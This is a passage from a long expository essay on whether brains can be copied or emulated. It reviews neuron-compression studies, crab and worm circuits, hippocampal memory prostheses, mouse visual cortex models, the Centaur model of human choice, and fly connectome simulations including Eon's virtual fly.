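The last model can capture what this neuron does with 8,000 numbers, less than a thousandth as many as the first model uses, because its design resembles a neuron's. Spieler and colleagues found that it needed between 10 and 20 internal memory values for accurate predictions, far more than simple neuron models usually have. It also had to combine its inputs in a strongly nonlinear way, so a neuron does much more than add up its inputs.

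The biggest weakness of both studies as evidence for copying is that the target was a simulation. It had no glia, nitric oxide or ATP signals, and it did not learn. The networks could learn only what the simulation's programmers had included, so their success does not answer Cao's argument. In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) imitated real cells instead, building electronic neurons and setting each type of ion channel using recordings from living ones. But responding correctly to current from an electrode is an easier test than responding correctly to signals from thousands of synapses.

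An AUC of 0.99 also sounds better than it is, because a neuron is silent in nearly every millisecond. In the test with the simple adding neuron, Beniaguev and colleagues let the network raise a false alarm in 0.2 per cent of milliseconds, or about two a second, which is roughly as many as the neuron's real pulses. Many of these were probably real pulses that the network placed a few milliseconds early or late. Nobody can tell from a single cell whether such errors would fade or accumulate in a whole brain.

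### Human neurons are harder to imitate

Human neurons may need a longer specification than rat neurons. In *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues reversed the earlier method. They kept the imitating network fixed at three layers, trained it on detailed simulations of 12 human and 12 rat neurons, and measured how badly it did. They turned its AUC into an index of complexity:

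index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2

The index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9. The human neurons averaged 0.38 and the rat neurons 0.22. The total area of a neuron's dendrites was the best single predictor of its index, accounting for 74 per cent of the variation. Human synapses also contributed to the higher human average, because their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

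Hebrew University's *The Secret of Human Intelligence* (2026), a press release for the published study, suggests that human intelligence may lie partly in the power of single brain cells. The evidence is thin, since the study compared two species and did not test what either kind of neuron contributes to thinking. The two kinds differ only modestly in how hard they are to copy. Their average scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997, so the same small network came close to imitating both.

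### Different cells, same rhythm

Copying would be easier if a circuit could work with parts that were only roughly right. The best evidence comes from the nerve cells that control the stomach in crabs and lobsters. A small group of these cells, called the pyloric circuit, produces a steady rhythm that moves food towards the gut. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a simplified pyloric circuit, each with a different combination of cell properties and synapse strengths. Around 2 per cent produced a realistic rhythm, and some versions with almost identical rhythms had very different cell properties and synapse strengths. Marder's group then measured the same neuron in different crabs and found that the strength of some of its electric currents varied two- to fourfold, although the animals' rhythms were normal.

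Healthy crabs differ from one another in their cell properties, which is evidence against the idea that a copy must match every property exactly. But roughly 98 per cent of the simulated circuits failed, so the values of these properties have to work together, even if no single value is essential. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues showed that a model neuron built from the average properties of several working ones could behave unlike any of them. Someone who measured one property in one brain and another in a second could also easily assemble a cell that did not work.

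Researchers have carried out the first step of the replacement thought experiment on this kind of circuit. *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues, 1992) describes how Marder's group connected computer-simulated neurons to living ones in real time. A team at the University of California, San Diego, later removed crucial neurons from a 14-cell lobster circuit, which disrupted its rhythm. The normal rhythm returned when they connected an electronic neuron made from $7.50 worth of parts, according to a university press release (UCSD, 1999). The team had to control only three variables, whereas a detailed model of the cell has hundreds.

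This success counts against the claim that only something very like a neuron could fill a neuron's role, because the electronic part had no metabolism and released no chemicals. But the researchers checked only whether a rhythm came back, not whether the circuit would still adjust to hunger, temperature or the animal's hormones over the following weeks. Crab circuits with similar rhythms at ordinary temperatures can break down in different ways when they get too hot, so a copy can match the original under ordinary conditions and still differ from it under stress.

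A stomach circuit also does the same job in every lobster, whereas memories differ from person to person. Randomly altering the synapses in a person's cortex, within the range found in healthy people, might leave its overall activity looking quite normal but erase much of what the person had learned. Tolerance for variation therefore helps someone who wants to build a working brain far more than someone who wants to copy a particular one.

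### Signals the wiring map leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* is the best test of how much we can learn from a wiring map, because biologists have had its map for decades. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) compared the map with measurements. They used light to activate single neurons in 113 immobilised worms while recording activity throughout the head. They measured 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all the pairs in the head. In 1,314 of the measured pairs, or 6 per cent, they were confident that activating the first neuron affected the second.

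Randi and colleagues then simulated the same experiment using the wiring map. The simulation predicted larger responses for pairs that had them, but the overall match was poor. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, it scored below zero, which is worse than predicting the average response for every pair. Part of the reason is that the map doesn't show how strong a connection is, and doesn't always show whether it excites or inhibits. But the match was still poor when they set the strength of each connection, and whether it excited or inhibited, to whatever fitted best, without adding connections.

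Some of the missing signals travel outside the synapses. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, which diffuse to other cells and act on any that have the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the measurements in mutant worms that can barely release neuropeptides. In 53 of the 1,314 pairs, one neuron's effect on the other seemed to disappear completely. These signals can act within seconds, about as fast as synaptic signals in the worm, so they do more than slowly adjust its general state.

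The 53 pairs are a minimum, since many other pairs probably use both kinds of signal. But neuropeptides explain only part of the mismatch. The mutants' responses agreed with the map slightly better than those of normal worms, but still poorly. Randi and colleagues add that diffusion may work unusually well in such a small animal. In a mammal's brain, it might be slower or reach less far.

The result is evidence against copying a brain from its wiring alone, but it is more encouraging for copying its functions. Randi and colleagues predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better from the measured effects of each neuron on the others than from the wiring map. Those measurements include the effects of neuropeptides, so no one has to model how the molecules diffuse. Haspel and colleagues propose a similar approach for the whole animal.

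The worm may also be unusually hard to model for its size. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, notes that the worm's roughly 300 neurons belong to about 100 types, so nearly every pair of neurons needs its own model. Humans have far more neurons per type. If all neurons of one type behave alike, researchers could model each type once and reuse the model.

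Giving each of 86 billion neurons its own 8,000 parameters would take nearly 700 trillion parameters, whereas giving one set to each of a few thousand types would take only tens of millions, plus the wiring. But the crab measurements show that neurons of the same type differ, and learning makes them differ more, so a realistic figure lies between the two.

### Copying without understanding

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, distinguishes two ways to proceed from a complete wiring map of a human brain. One is to measure and model how each kind of neuron responds to its inputs, connect the models, and run the result without knowing how it works. This is the method in the replacement thought experiment. The other, which Byrnes calls "reverse engineering", is to find out what the brain's circuits do, especially how they learn, and write software that does the same. He thinks only the second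 is realistic, because a builder who doesn't understand a brain has to reproduce every quirk in case it matters.

One of his examples is the group of neurons that controls the release of milk. While a baby suckles, these cells fire together every few minutes, and each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin. A programmer who understood this could reproduce it in a line or two of code, but researchers took decades to reproduce it from the properties of the individual cells, even though they knew what behaviour they were looking for. The model that succeeded, in 2008, had to include dendrites that release chemicals as well as receive them.

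A neuron's response can also depend on what happened hours earlier. Animals learn to avoid a food that makes them ill a few hours after they eat it. In one part of the cortex, a new taste sets off chemical changes inside neurons, one lasting about three hours and another about eight. An experimenter who assumed that such a neuron's response depended only on the last few seconds would find its behaviour baffling. Spieler and colleagues' compact model of a neuron normally has memories of 150 milliseconds or less, which is long enough for the simulation it imitates but too short for a cell like this.

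Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many odd kinds of neuron and synapse to describe as it has circuits to understand. He puts the number of circuits at no more than the low thousands, because only about 20,000 genes encode proteins and they have to build the rest of the body too. But the same genes also build the neurons, so this limit helps someone cataloguing the parts as much as someone trying to understand the circuits.

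His stronger point is that when a simulation of an unfamiliar circuit goes wrong, the builder doesn't know which missing detail is responsible, or whether a small discrepancy matters. A builder who knows what the circuit is for can judge what to leave out. In the lobster experiment, for example, the researchers could reduce a cell to three variables because they knew its job was to help keep a rhythm. The drop from ten million parameters to 8,000 also came from choosing a design based on some knowledge of how neurons combine signals. But understanding the milk circuit also took decades, so Byrnes's route may not be quicker unless most circuits are easier to understand than to build from their parts.

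One person who objected to Byrnes's argument proposed skipping the neurons. Engineers would film a mouse in a laboratory full of sensors, build a matching simulated world, and train a network to control a simulated mouse until it behaved like the real one. A second network could then learn to predict the first network's settings from brain scans. This avoids measuring receptors, but much of what happens inside a brain can't be determined from behaviour, so the scans would have to supply the rest. The plan is better suited to making something as capable as a mouse than to copying a particular mouse.

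Another commenter defended bottom-up simulation, arguing that nobody could be sure a simplified copy had kept everything important. Byrnes's approach does carry this risk, because a builder who relies on understanding to decide which details are safe to drop may be wrong. A third commenter took the lack of a convincing copy of the worm as a sign that copying a human brain was a long way off. Byrnes thought this went too far, because someone who had worked on simulating the worm was still hopeful about copying human brains. He acknowledged that he did not know the details of the worm work.

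### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

The first version of the intricacy objection is that a neuron's function is too complicated to write down. The measurements make this look doubtful for fast electrical signalling, but not for learning, slow chemistry or glia, which none of the fitting experiments included. Anyone who wants to preserve a particular person's memories has to account for all of these or show that it is safe to ignore them. A project to build a typical human mind could leave out more, and one aiming only for human-level ability would not need neurons of any kind.

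Hebrew University suggests that artificial networks might improve if each unit were as powerful as a biological neuron, but the neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage. The 2026 preprint *What can a neuron compute* addresses part of the question by testing a single simulated neuron, which did markedly worse when the researchers collapsed its dendrites. That is good evidence that the neuron was using its dendrites, but another design might do the same work without them. For example, the seven-layer network that matched the neuron in Beniaguev and colleagues' experiment was made entirely of simple artificial units.

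McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, call deep networks the most plausible man-made versions of sophisticated cognitive functions so far. Cao could reply that a machine can give the same answer as a person without going through the same process. In discussing problem solving, she says that an answer is equally good whether a machine speaks it or displays it on a screen, but that the process behind it may still depend on the material that carries it out. Her distinction is important for deciding whether a machine has human mental states, but a machine that gives the right answer has solved the problem whatever process it used. The chemistry of ATP therefore matters to problem solving only if no other process can produce the answer.

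## Models fitted to recorded brain signals and human behaviour

Several groups have tried, on a limited scale, what the reverse-engineering argument proposes. They recorded a system's inputs and outputs, fitted a model to them, and tested the model on new cases. The systems range from a connection inside the hippocampus to people making choices in psychology experiments.

### A prosthesis for the hippocampus

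The hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain, helps form new memories. Neurons in one part of it, CA3, send signals to neurons in the next, CA1. Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Robert Hampson and their colleagues have spent decades developing a device that could carry those signals if the connection were damaged.

The device records pulses from CA3 neurons and uses a model to predict when CA1 neurons should fire in response. According to *Memory Prosthesis*, the model converts incoming pulses into a changing voltage, adds the after-effects of the CA1 neuron's own recent pulses and random noise, and produces a pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Electrodes then stimulate CA1 in the predicted pattern. *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus* reports that the device delivered this stimulation in rats within 50 milliseconds of detecting the CA3 signals.

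In one experiment, researchers chemically damaged the connection between CA3 and CA1, two regions of the hippocampus, in rats trained on a memory task. The rats succeeded in over 90 per cent of trials with the device, which ran a fitted model of the connection, and in under 50 per cent without it. The model therefore replaced enough of the damaged connection's function to restore the skill.

Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, reported the first human test. Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) explains that the eight epilepsy patients already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. The team recorded each patient's neurons during a memory task and fitted a model to the trials the patient got right. It then stimulated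 CA1 while the patient looked at other pictures. Stimulation improved performance by 37 per cent when patients had to pick out a picture after a short delay, and by 35 per cent when they had to recognise photographs seen up to 75 minutes earlier.

These are improvements relative to the patients' usual scores, so the gains in percentage points were smaller. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) gives the scores for a larger group of 24 patients. Some patients received stimulation from the original model, which calculates a new pattern from CA3 activity as each picture appears. Others received a fixed pattern for each category of picture, such as animals or tools, worked out beforehand from the patient's own recordings. A few received both. On about a third of trials, the team deliberately used a wrong pattern, either random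 or from another category.

| Patients and type of stimulation | Recognised later, model's pattern (%) | Recognised later, no stimulation (%) | Recognised later, wrong pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired memory, calculated as they looked | 73.1 | 54.9 | 40.3 |
| Normal memory, calculated as they looked | 88.2 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Impaired memory, fixed for each category | 77.8 | 65.2 | 63.7 |
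| Normal memory, fixed for each category | 80.9 | 71.4 | 73.9 |

Patients with impaired memory did worse with random patterns than with no stimulation, so electrical stimulation alone doesn't explain the benefit of the model's patterns. But no row of the table represents more than ten patients. The results for fixed patterns also leave out pictures of buildings, because stimulation always reduced performance on those pictures, so they probably overstate how well that method worked.

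A later trial, reported in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), tested the fixed patterns one category at a time in 14 patients, giving 67 usable patient-category combinations. The pattern for the right category significantly improved recognition in nine combinations and worsened it in five. A pattern for the wrong category improved recognition in seven and worsened it in nine. With only six or seven stimulated trials per combination, the researchers estimate that their tests had about a 10 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the team had found a patient's code for "animal" or "tool", especially since wrong patterns helped almost as often as right ones.

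The original model is better supported. At best, it is a behavioural match for a small piece of the brain, because it reproduces how CA1's firing depends on CA3's without representing the receptors, glia or chemistry in between. *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* describes a statistical test that the team can use to check this match directly, by comparing predicted pulses with recorded ones. This tests the model better than a memory score, which could improve for other reasons. The human trials did not go far beyond the training data, since the team tested each patient's model on the same kind of task a few days later.

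They also didn't replace any part of the brain. Hampson describes the device as a boost to the memory a patient still has. A true replacement would be harder to fit, because the model learns from successful memories, and a patient whose hippocampus has stopped working can't supply any. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that a fitted model becomes less accurate as the brain and electrodes change, and they recommend recalibrating it every two to four weeks. The chips in Pylyshyn's thought experiment would have to adjust to such changes by themselves.

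### A model of the mouse visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, modelled far more neurons, in the visual cortex of mice. They showed videos to mice that could walk on a treadmill with their heads held still, and recorded a fluorescent signal that rises when a neuron is active. Their artificial network receives the video along with the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size. A large shared part, called the core, extracts visual features. Each neuron has its own weights, which combine the features at one point in the scene to predict that neuron's response.

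The researchers trained the core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice. To model a new mouse, they left the core unchanged and fitted only the remaining parts. They measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and recorded responses, adjusted for noise so that a perfect model would score 1. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, the median score across neurons passed 0.65 on videos the model had not seen. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed over an hour of recordings to do as well.

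The core was trained only on natural videos, but it also helped to predict responses to still photographs, flashing dots, moving noise and small patches of drifting stripes. For the stripes, the median score passed 0.55 after 16 minutes of video from the new mouse. The model could also estimate which angle of line or edge a neuron responded to most. Its estimate typically differed from the measured angle by 4 degrees among the 11 per cent of neurons with the strongest preference for a particular angle.

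This is a much harder test than the prosthesis faced, because both the animals and the type of image were new. Still, a correlation of 0.65 means the model misses more than half of the variation that a perfect model could predict. The recordings also captured only about six or seven frames a second, too few to show the timing of individual pulses.

In a project called MICrONS, researchers recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in one mouse, then mapped the same cubic millimetre of tissue with an electron microscope. Wang and colleagues fitted their model to the activity without giving it any anatomical data. They then used the model's weights for each neuron to predict which of 11 types, defined by shape, the cell belonged to. They were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent by chance. Cell type and image quality both vary with depth, but the weights still improved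 the predictions after the researchers took depth into account.

How a neuron responds therefore reveals something about its structure. It also gives clues to its connections, since *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* found that neurons with similar responses to video tend to be connected. But about two-thirds of the guesses about cell type were wrong, and a model can contain clues to a brain's structure without working the way the brain does.

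The neurons in Wang and colleagues' model never send signals to one another, because each gets its response separately from the model's core. Deleting one would leave the others unchanged, whereas silencing a neuron in a mouse can affect every cell it connects to. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) suggest judging whether scientists understand a circuit partly by whether they can predict what happens when they silence neurons or cut connections. Models based on wiring maps can at least be used to attempt such predictions. Wang and colleagues' model reproduces only the neurons' responses, not the connections between them, though it does so for thousands of individual neurons at once.

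It is also a model of a mouse watching a screen. Leaving out the mouse's running and pupil size made predictions only 2.8 per cent less accurate, and leaving out eye and head position made them 2.3 per cent less accurate. These small effects are weak evidence about how much a body matters, because the mouse's movements did not change what the video showed. Wang and colleagues say that future models should cover animals behaving naturally.

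The most encouraging finding for the reverse-engineering argument is that data from eight mice made it quicker to model another mouse. If much of what neurons do is common to a species, researchers would not have to measure every brain from scratch. They would still have to measure whatever makes an individual different, including its memories.

### Centaur and human choices

Researchers can also fit a model to human behaviour alone, without brain recordings. For *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions, what each participant saw and what they chose. The experiments covered about 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices. The team then further trained Llama 3.1, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, to predict those choices, and called the result Centaur.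 They left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to only 0.15 per cent of the original number.

The table shows the typical probability that each model assigned to the choice a person made, calculated from the average scores that Binz and colleagues report. For comparison, they used models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment.

| What was new in the test | Centaur (%) | Llama before the extra training (%) | Psychologists' models (%) |
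|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people | 64 | 56 | 57 |
| The story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| The number of options, three instead of two | 66 | 54 | 38 |
| The whole subject, logical reasoning | 19 | 15 | No suitable model |

Centaur predicted best in every row. The test with three options was only partly new, because the training data included similar tasks with more than three. Logical reasoning was a bigger change, because Binz and colleagues had excluded all such experiments from training. The low scores on logical reasoning are hard to compare with the others, because answers are harder to predict when a question has more possible answers.

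In these tests, Centaur received all of a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one. In a harder test, the researchers had it play on its own, based on its own earlier choices. It earned about as much as people did in a game that requires balancing a familiar option against a less familiar one. It also reproduced the range of strategies people use in the spaceship game, where some players use their knowledge of where each ship goes to plan, and others tend to repeat whatever was recently rewarded.

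*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that this game has no objectively correct answers, and that psychologists designed it to identify the processes behind people's choices. But they infer those processes from the choices, so a model that imitated the choices well enough would appear to use those processes even if it didn't. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of the mind and towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Pirolli adds that Binz and colleagues originally called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition, but toned down this claim in the final version.

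One of Binz and colleagues' own results supports the critics. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts had rated them positively. Using another language model and Centaur's predictions, the researchers found a short formula that combined two rules, preferring the product with more positive ratings and giving more weight to the more reliable experts. The formula fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did. Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters, works very differently from the one-line formula, so at least one of them must be an incorrect account of how people decide.

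Binz and colleagues also tested whether Centaur's internal activity could predict human brain scans. It predicted scans of 94 people playing a version of the spaceship game better than Llama's did. For scans of people reading sentences, the average improvement in correlation was only 0.007. Han, Poggio and Cheung's tests on artificial networks suggest that even a high score of this kind would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Centaur therefore matches human behaviour well, but there is no convincing evidence that it works by the same mechanism as the brain.

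Centaur's match to human behaviour also covers only part of human cognition. The experiments mostly test learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues chose only those they could put into words without losing much information. This excludes most tasks that require precise vision or skilled movement. The data also don't include participants' ages or personalities, so Centaur models a population and can adapt to an individual only through the choices that person has already made in the experiment.

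Other researchers have tried to model particular people. According to *The AI interviewer*, Park and colleagues built more than 1,000 software agents, each based on an interview with a different person. The agents matched their subjects' answers to a large social survey nearly as well as the subjects reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This is impressive, but an interview about someone's life probably reveals the kind of opinions a survey covers. Like Zanichelli and colleagues' diary model, the agents also lack information about any event the person never mentioned.

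### Language models as imitations of human writing

Like Centaur, language models learn to predict what a person will produce next, but from far more human output than any psychologist could collect. Even before its extra training, Llama, the language model Centaur is built on, predicted choices in psychology experiments almost as well as models that psychologists had built for the purpose. It had evidently learned a good deal from text alone about how people decide. A smaller version of Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, did well on experiments close to its training data but was less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Much of Centaur's ability to handle new experiments therefore probably comes from the underlying language model.

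Language models are good evidence that a system can learn to behave like people in many situations without anyone examining a brain. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can copy a brain, because their training differs in several ways from what the reverse-engineering argument describes.

The argument is about a single brain, but the text comes from millions of people, so a model trained on it is not a copy of any one of them. To predict the rest of a letter from its opening, the model has to infer whether the writer is a lawyer, a teenager or a swindler. It learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and can combine knowledge that no single writer has. Pooling text from many people also makes learning easier, as pooling did with the eight mice, because people share a language and many facts.

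Most of the writers' inputs are also missing. When a nurse writes down a patient's temperature, the number comes from a thermometer reading that the model doesn't receive. The model can at best estimate how likely each temperature is from the preceding words. Even a perfect predictor of text would therefore have learned to make an estimate that no nurse needs to make, instead of the nurse's rule for turning inputs into outputs, which is to copy the reading. Centaur's extra training fits the reverse-engineering argument better in this respect, because its data include most of what the participants saw.

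Language models also work differently from brains internally. Max Schons, who co-wrote *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, told the Allen Institute that they are brain simulators in a sense, because they replicate some human behaviour, but that they don't process information with the brain's architecture. Matching behaviour doesn't determine the mechanism, so there was little reason to expect training on text to produce one like ours. Binz and colleagues mention a behavioural difference too, which is that people deliberately try options they know little about to learn more, but many language models don't.

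The biggest difference comes from training that doesn't imitate people. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually have it produce its own answers and adjust it to make the highly rated ones more likely. If people rate the answers, the model learns to produce what they like to read, which isn't necessarily what they would write. If a program checks the answers, as it can for much of mathematics and coding, the model can learn any method that works, including one no person has used.

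This makes it hard to say how far beyond their training data language models have succeeded. Ordinary questions may closely resemble something in the training text. The clearest successes on new material, such as solving open problems in mathematics and learning the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, come from models that were also extensively trained on rewards. Nobody had written down the solutions to those open problems, so the models can't have been imitating someone who knew them. These successes are strong evidence that a machine can match people at difficult intellectual work, but they don't show that copying people is enough to do so.

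## Simulations of whole nervous systems built from wiring maps

Modellers can simulate an animal's nervous system from a map of its wiring and see what behaviour results, rather than fitting a model to the animal's behaviour. So far they can do this with complete maps only for a few small animals, mainly the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly.

### From a wiring map to a running model

To map a brain, researchers stain it with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. For the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, the corrections took 33 person-years. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes the result as a large table in which each entry, *A*ᵢⱼ, is the number of synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*. Like the worm's map, the table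 leaves out the strength of each synapse, and it also leaves out how long a signal takes and how easily each neuron fires.

The simplest way to fill these gaps is to give every neuron the same properties. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, did this for 127,400 neurons in a fly's brain. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, later reused the same settings. The voltage *v* of each neuron follows the rule

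τ d*v*/d*t* = *v*₀ − *v* + *g*

Here *v*₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts, and *g* is the neuron's recent input, which fades over about 5 milliseconds. The constant τ, 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage responds. When the voltage passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and returns to rest. Each incoming pulse raises *g* by 0.275 millivolts per synapse if the sending neuron is excitatory, and lowers it by the same amount if the neuron is inhibitory. With these numbers, a single pulse from one neuron can make a resting neuron fire only if at least about 160 synapses connect them. Otherwise, several inputs have to arrive close together in time.

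| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and through how many synapses | Measured from the images |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Inferred by software that guesses its chemical transmitter from the images |
| Firing threshold and timing | Borrowed from earlier recordings and models, and the same for every neuron |
| Effect of one synapse | A single number that the modellers tuned |
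| Electrical synapses, hormones and background activity | Left out |
| Shape of the body | Measured from scans of a real fly |
| Links between the brain and the body | Usually chosen by hand or learned in training |

Even the measured parts contain errors. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, 4 per cent of the synapses connect a neuron to itself, and the map's makers think most of these are mistakes. One class of neuron involved in memory has about 37 outgoing synapses per cell in this map, but about 200 in an earlier one.

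### Why 302 neurons are still hard to simulate

Biologists have had much of the worm's wiring map since 1986, but nobody has produced a faithful simulation of its 302 neurons. Haspel and colleagues blame a lack of data. The OpenWorm project combined the map with fairly solid knowledge of the worm's muscles and the physics of its swimming, and began to list the ion channels in its neurons. But it lacked measurements of how the neurons affect one another. Nobody can work out these effects from the worm's movements or its ordinary neural activity, because many different sets of properties could produce the same result, as in the crab's stomach circuit.

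Even a worm's neurons can handle separate signals in different parts of the cell, and the wiring varies somewhat from worm to worm.

Haspel and colleagues want to use light to activate chosen neurons while recording the others. They estimate that one set-up running continuously could test about 50,000 worms a year, compared with the 113 that Randi and colleagues used for their atlas of the worm's signals. Testing 50,000 worms would be enough to measure the effect of stimulating every pair of neurons, about 90,000 combinations. Because biologists can identify the same neuron in each worm, Haspel's team could pool the results and train a model to find each neuron's function.

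Testing pairs of neurons is important because one neuron's effect may depend on whether another is active. But it may also depend on two others, and there are about 4.5 million possible groups of three. The plan therefore works only if researchers can infer most of a neuron's behaviour from a small sample of its possible inputs. Pooling data from different worms is also risky because, if worms differ enough, a model of the average worm might behave unlike any real one, as model neurons built from averages have done.

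These are good reasons to try the method on a worm before a larger animal. The cost is also modest for big science. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' longer report, lists a complete worm project among those that would cost roughly $10 million or more.

### What a fly's wiring predicts

When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In Shiu and colleagues' model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made MN9 fire in every simulation. After the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only 1 of 100. They had tuned the effect of a synapse so that sugar would drive MN9, so the original result was partly due to that tuning. But the shuffled networks used the same setting, so the result also depended on the pattern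 of connections.

A better test used 106 types of neuron from the fly's feeding area. The model predicted that activating any of 11 types would make MN9 fire. Shiu and colleagues then used light to activate each of the 106 types in living flies. The flies extended their proboscis for 10 of those 11 types, and for 4 of the 95 types that the model predicted would have no effect. The model's overall accuracy was 95 per cent, but a model that always predicted no movement would have scored 87 per cent. Getting 10 of 11 positive predictions right is much harder than scoring well overall, because only 14 of the 106 types caused the movement.

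The model's errors are also informative. A cell type called Phantom makes a living fly extend its proboscis but doesn't have this effect in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit a neuron that inhibits feeding, but that neuron is already silent in the model, so inhibiting it changes nothing. The model also missed the role of a cell type called Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues blocked neuropeptide processing in those cells, the effect was the same as silencing them, which suggests that Usnea depends on neuropeptide signals, which the wiring map doesn't record.

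Another approach is to let a computer find the missing properties. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. They assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left 734 unknown numbers. Without the wiring map there would have been more than a million. They adjusted those numbers until the network could detect motion in videos, without using any recordings of neural activity.

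The trained networks' predictions matched results from 26 earlier studies of real flies. Lappalainen and colleagues used the typical prediction of the ten best networks to correctly identify whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to light or to darkness. The networks also identified the cells known to respond to movement in a particular direction. Networks with the right wiring but random properties still predicted the responses to light and darkness correctly but predicted direction poorly, so training was necessary. The detailed map was also necessary, because networks that had only the connections between cell types predicted activity poorly.

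This is one of the best results for the reverse-engineering argument, because the model matched brain activity it had never been fitted to. The approach depends on knowing what the circuit is for. Researchers can confidently train a model of a motion-detecting circuit to detect motion, but they have no equally clear training task for most of a human brain.

### How many neurons to record

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their network 50 times with the same wiring and task, and got a variety of solutions. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this ambiguity mathematically in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They used one artificial network, the teacher, to stand in for a brain, and trained a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's activity. The student had the same wiring as the teacher but different cell properties. They found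 that the wiring often does not determine how the network behaves, even when both networks perform the same task.

Recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons can make up for this, according to an abstract on the seminar site World Wide (2024). It can be enough to make the student's activity match the teacher's, even in neurons that nobody recorded. The theory also indicates which neurons would be most useful to record. This is encouraging for large brains, where recording every cell may never be practical. But the student's neurons are of the same general kind as the teacher's, and only their settings are unknown. If real neurons follow rules that a model leaves out, no choice of settings will be right, and a few recordings may not reveal the problem.

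### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off its antennae, and eating. The company's chief executive announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." A co-founder, Alex Wissner-Gross, called it "a copy of a biological brain", as Futurism reported.

The company's technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. Eon connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a published simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. The two exchange information every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

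1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. A program reads a few of the neurons that carry commands to the body and converts their activity into instructions such as "walk forward", "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the instructions, and the movement changes what the fly senses next.

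The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each neuron's activity should affect the body. Over 1,000 neurons carry commands from a fly's brain, but Eon used only a handful. The company also ran Lappalainen and colleagues' model of vision, but describes its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

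Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon left out about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, that coordinate a real fly's legs. A short script that made the body groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video. This criticism is fair, because choosing among a few ready-made actions is too easy to show whether the brain model is doing something realistic. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

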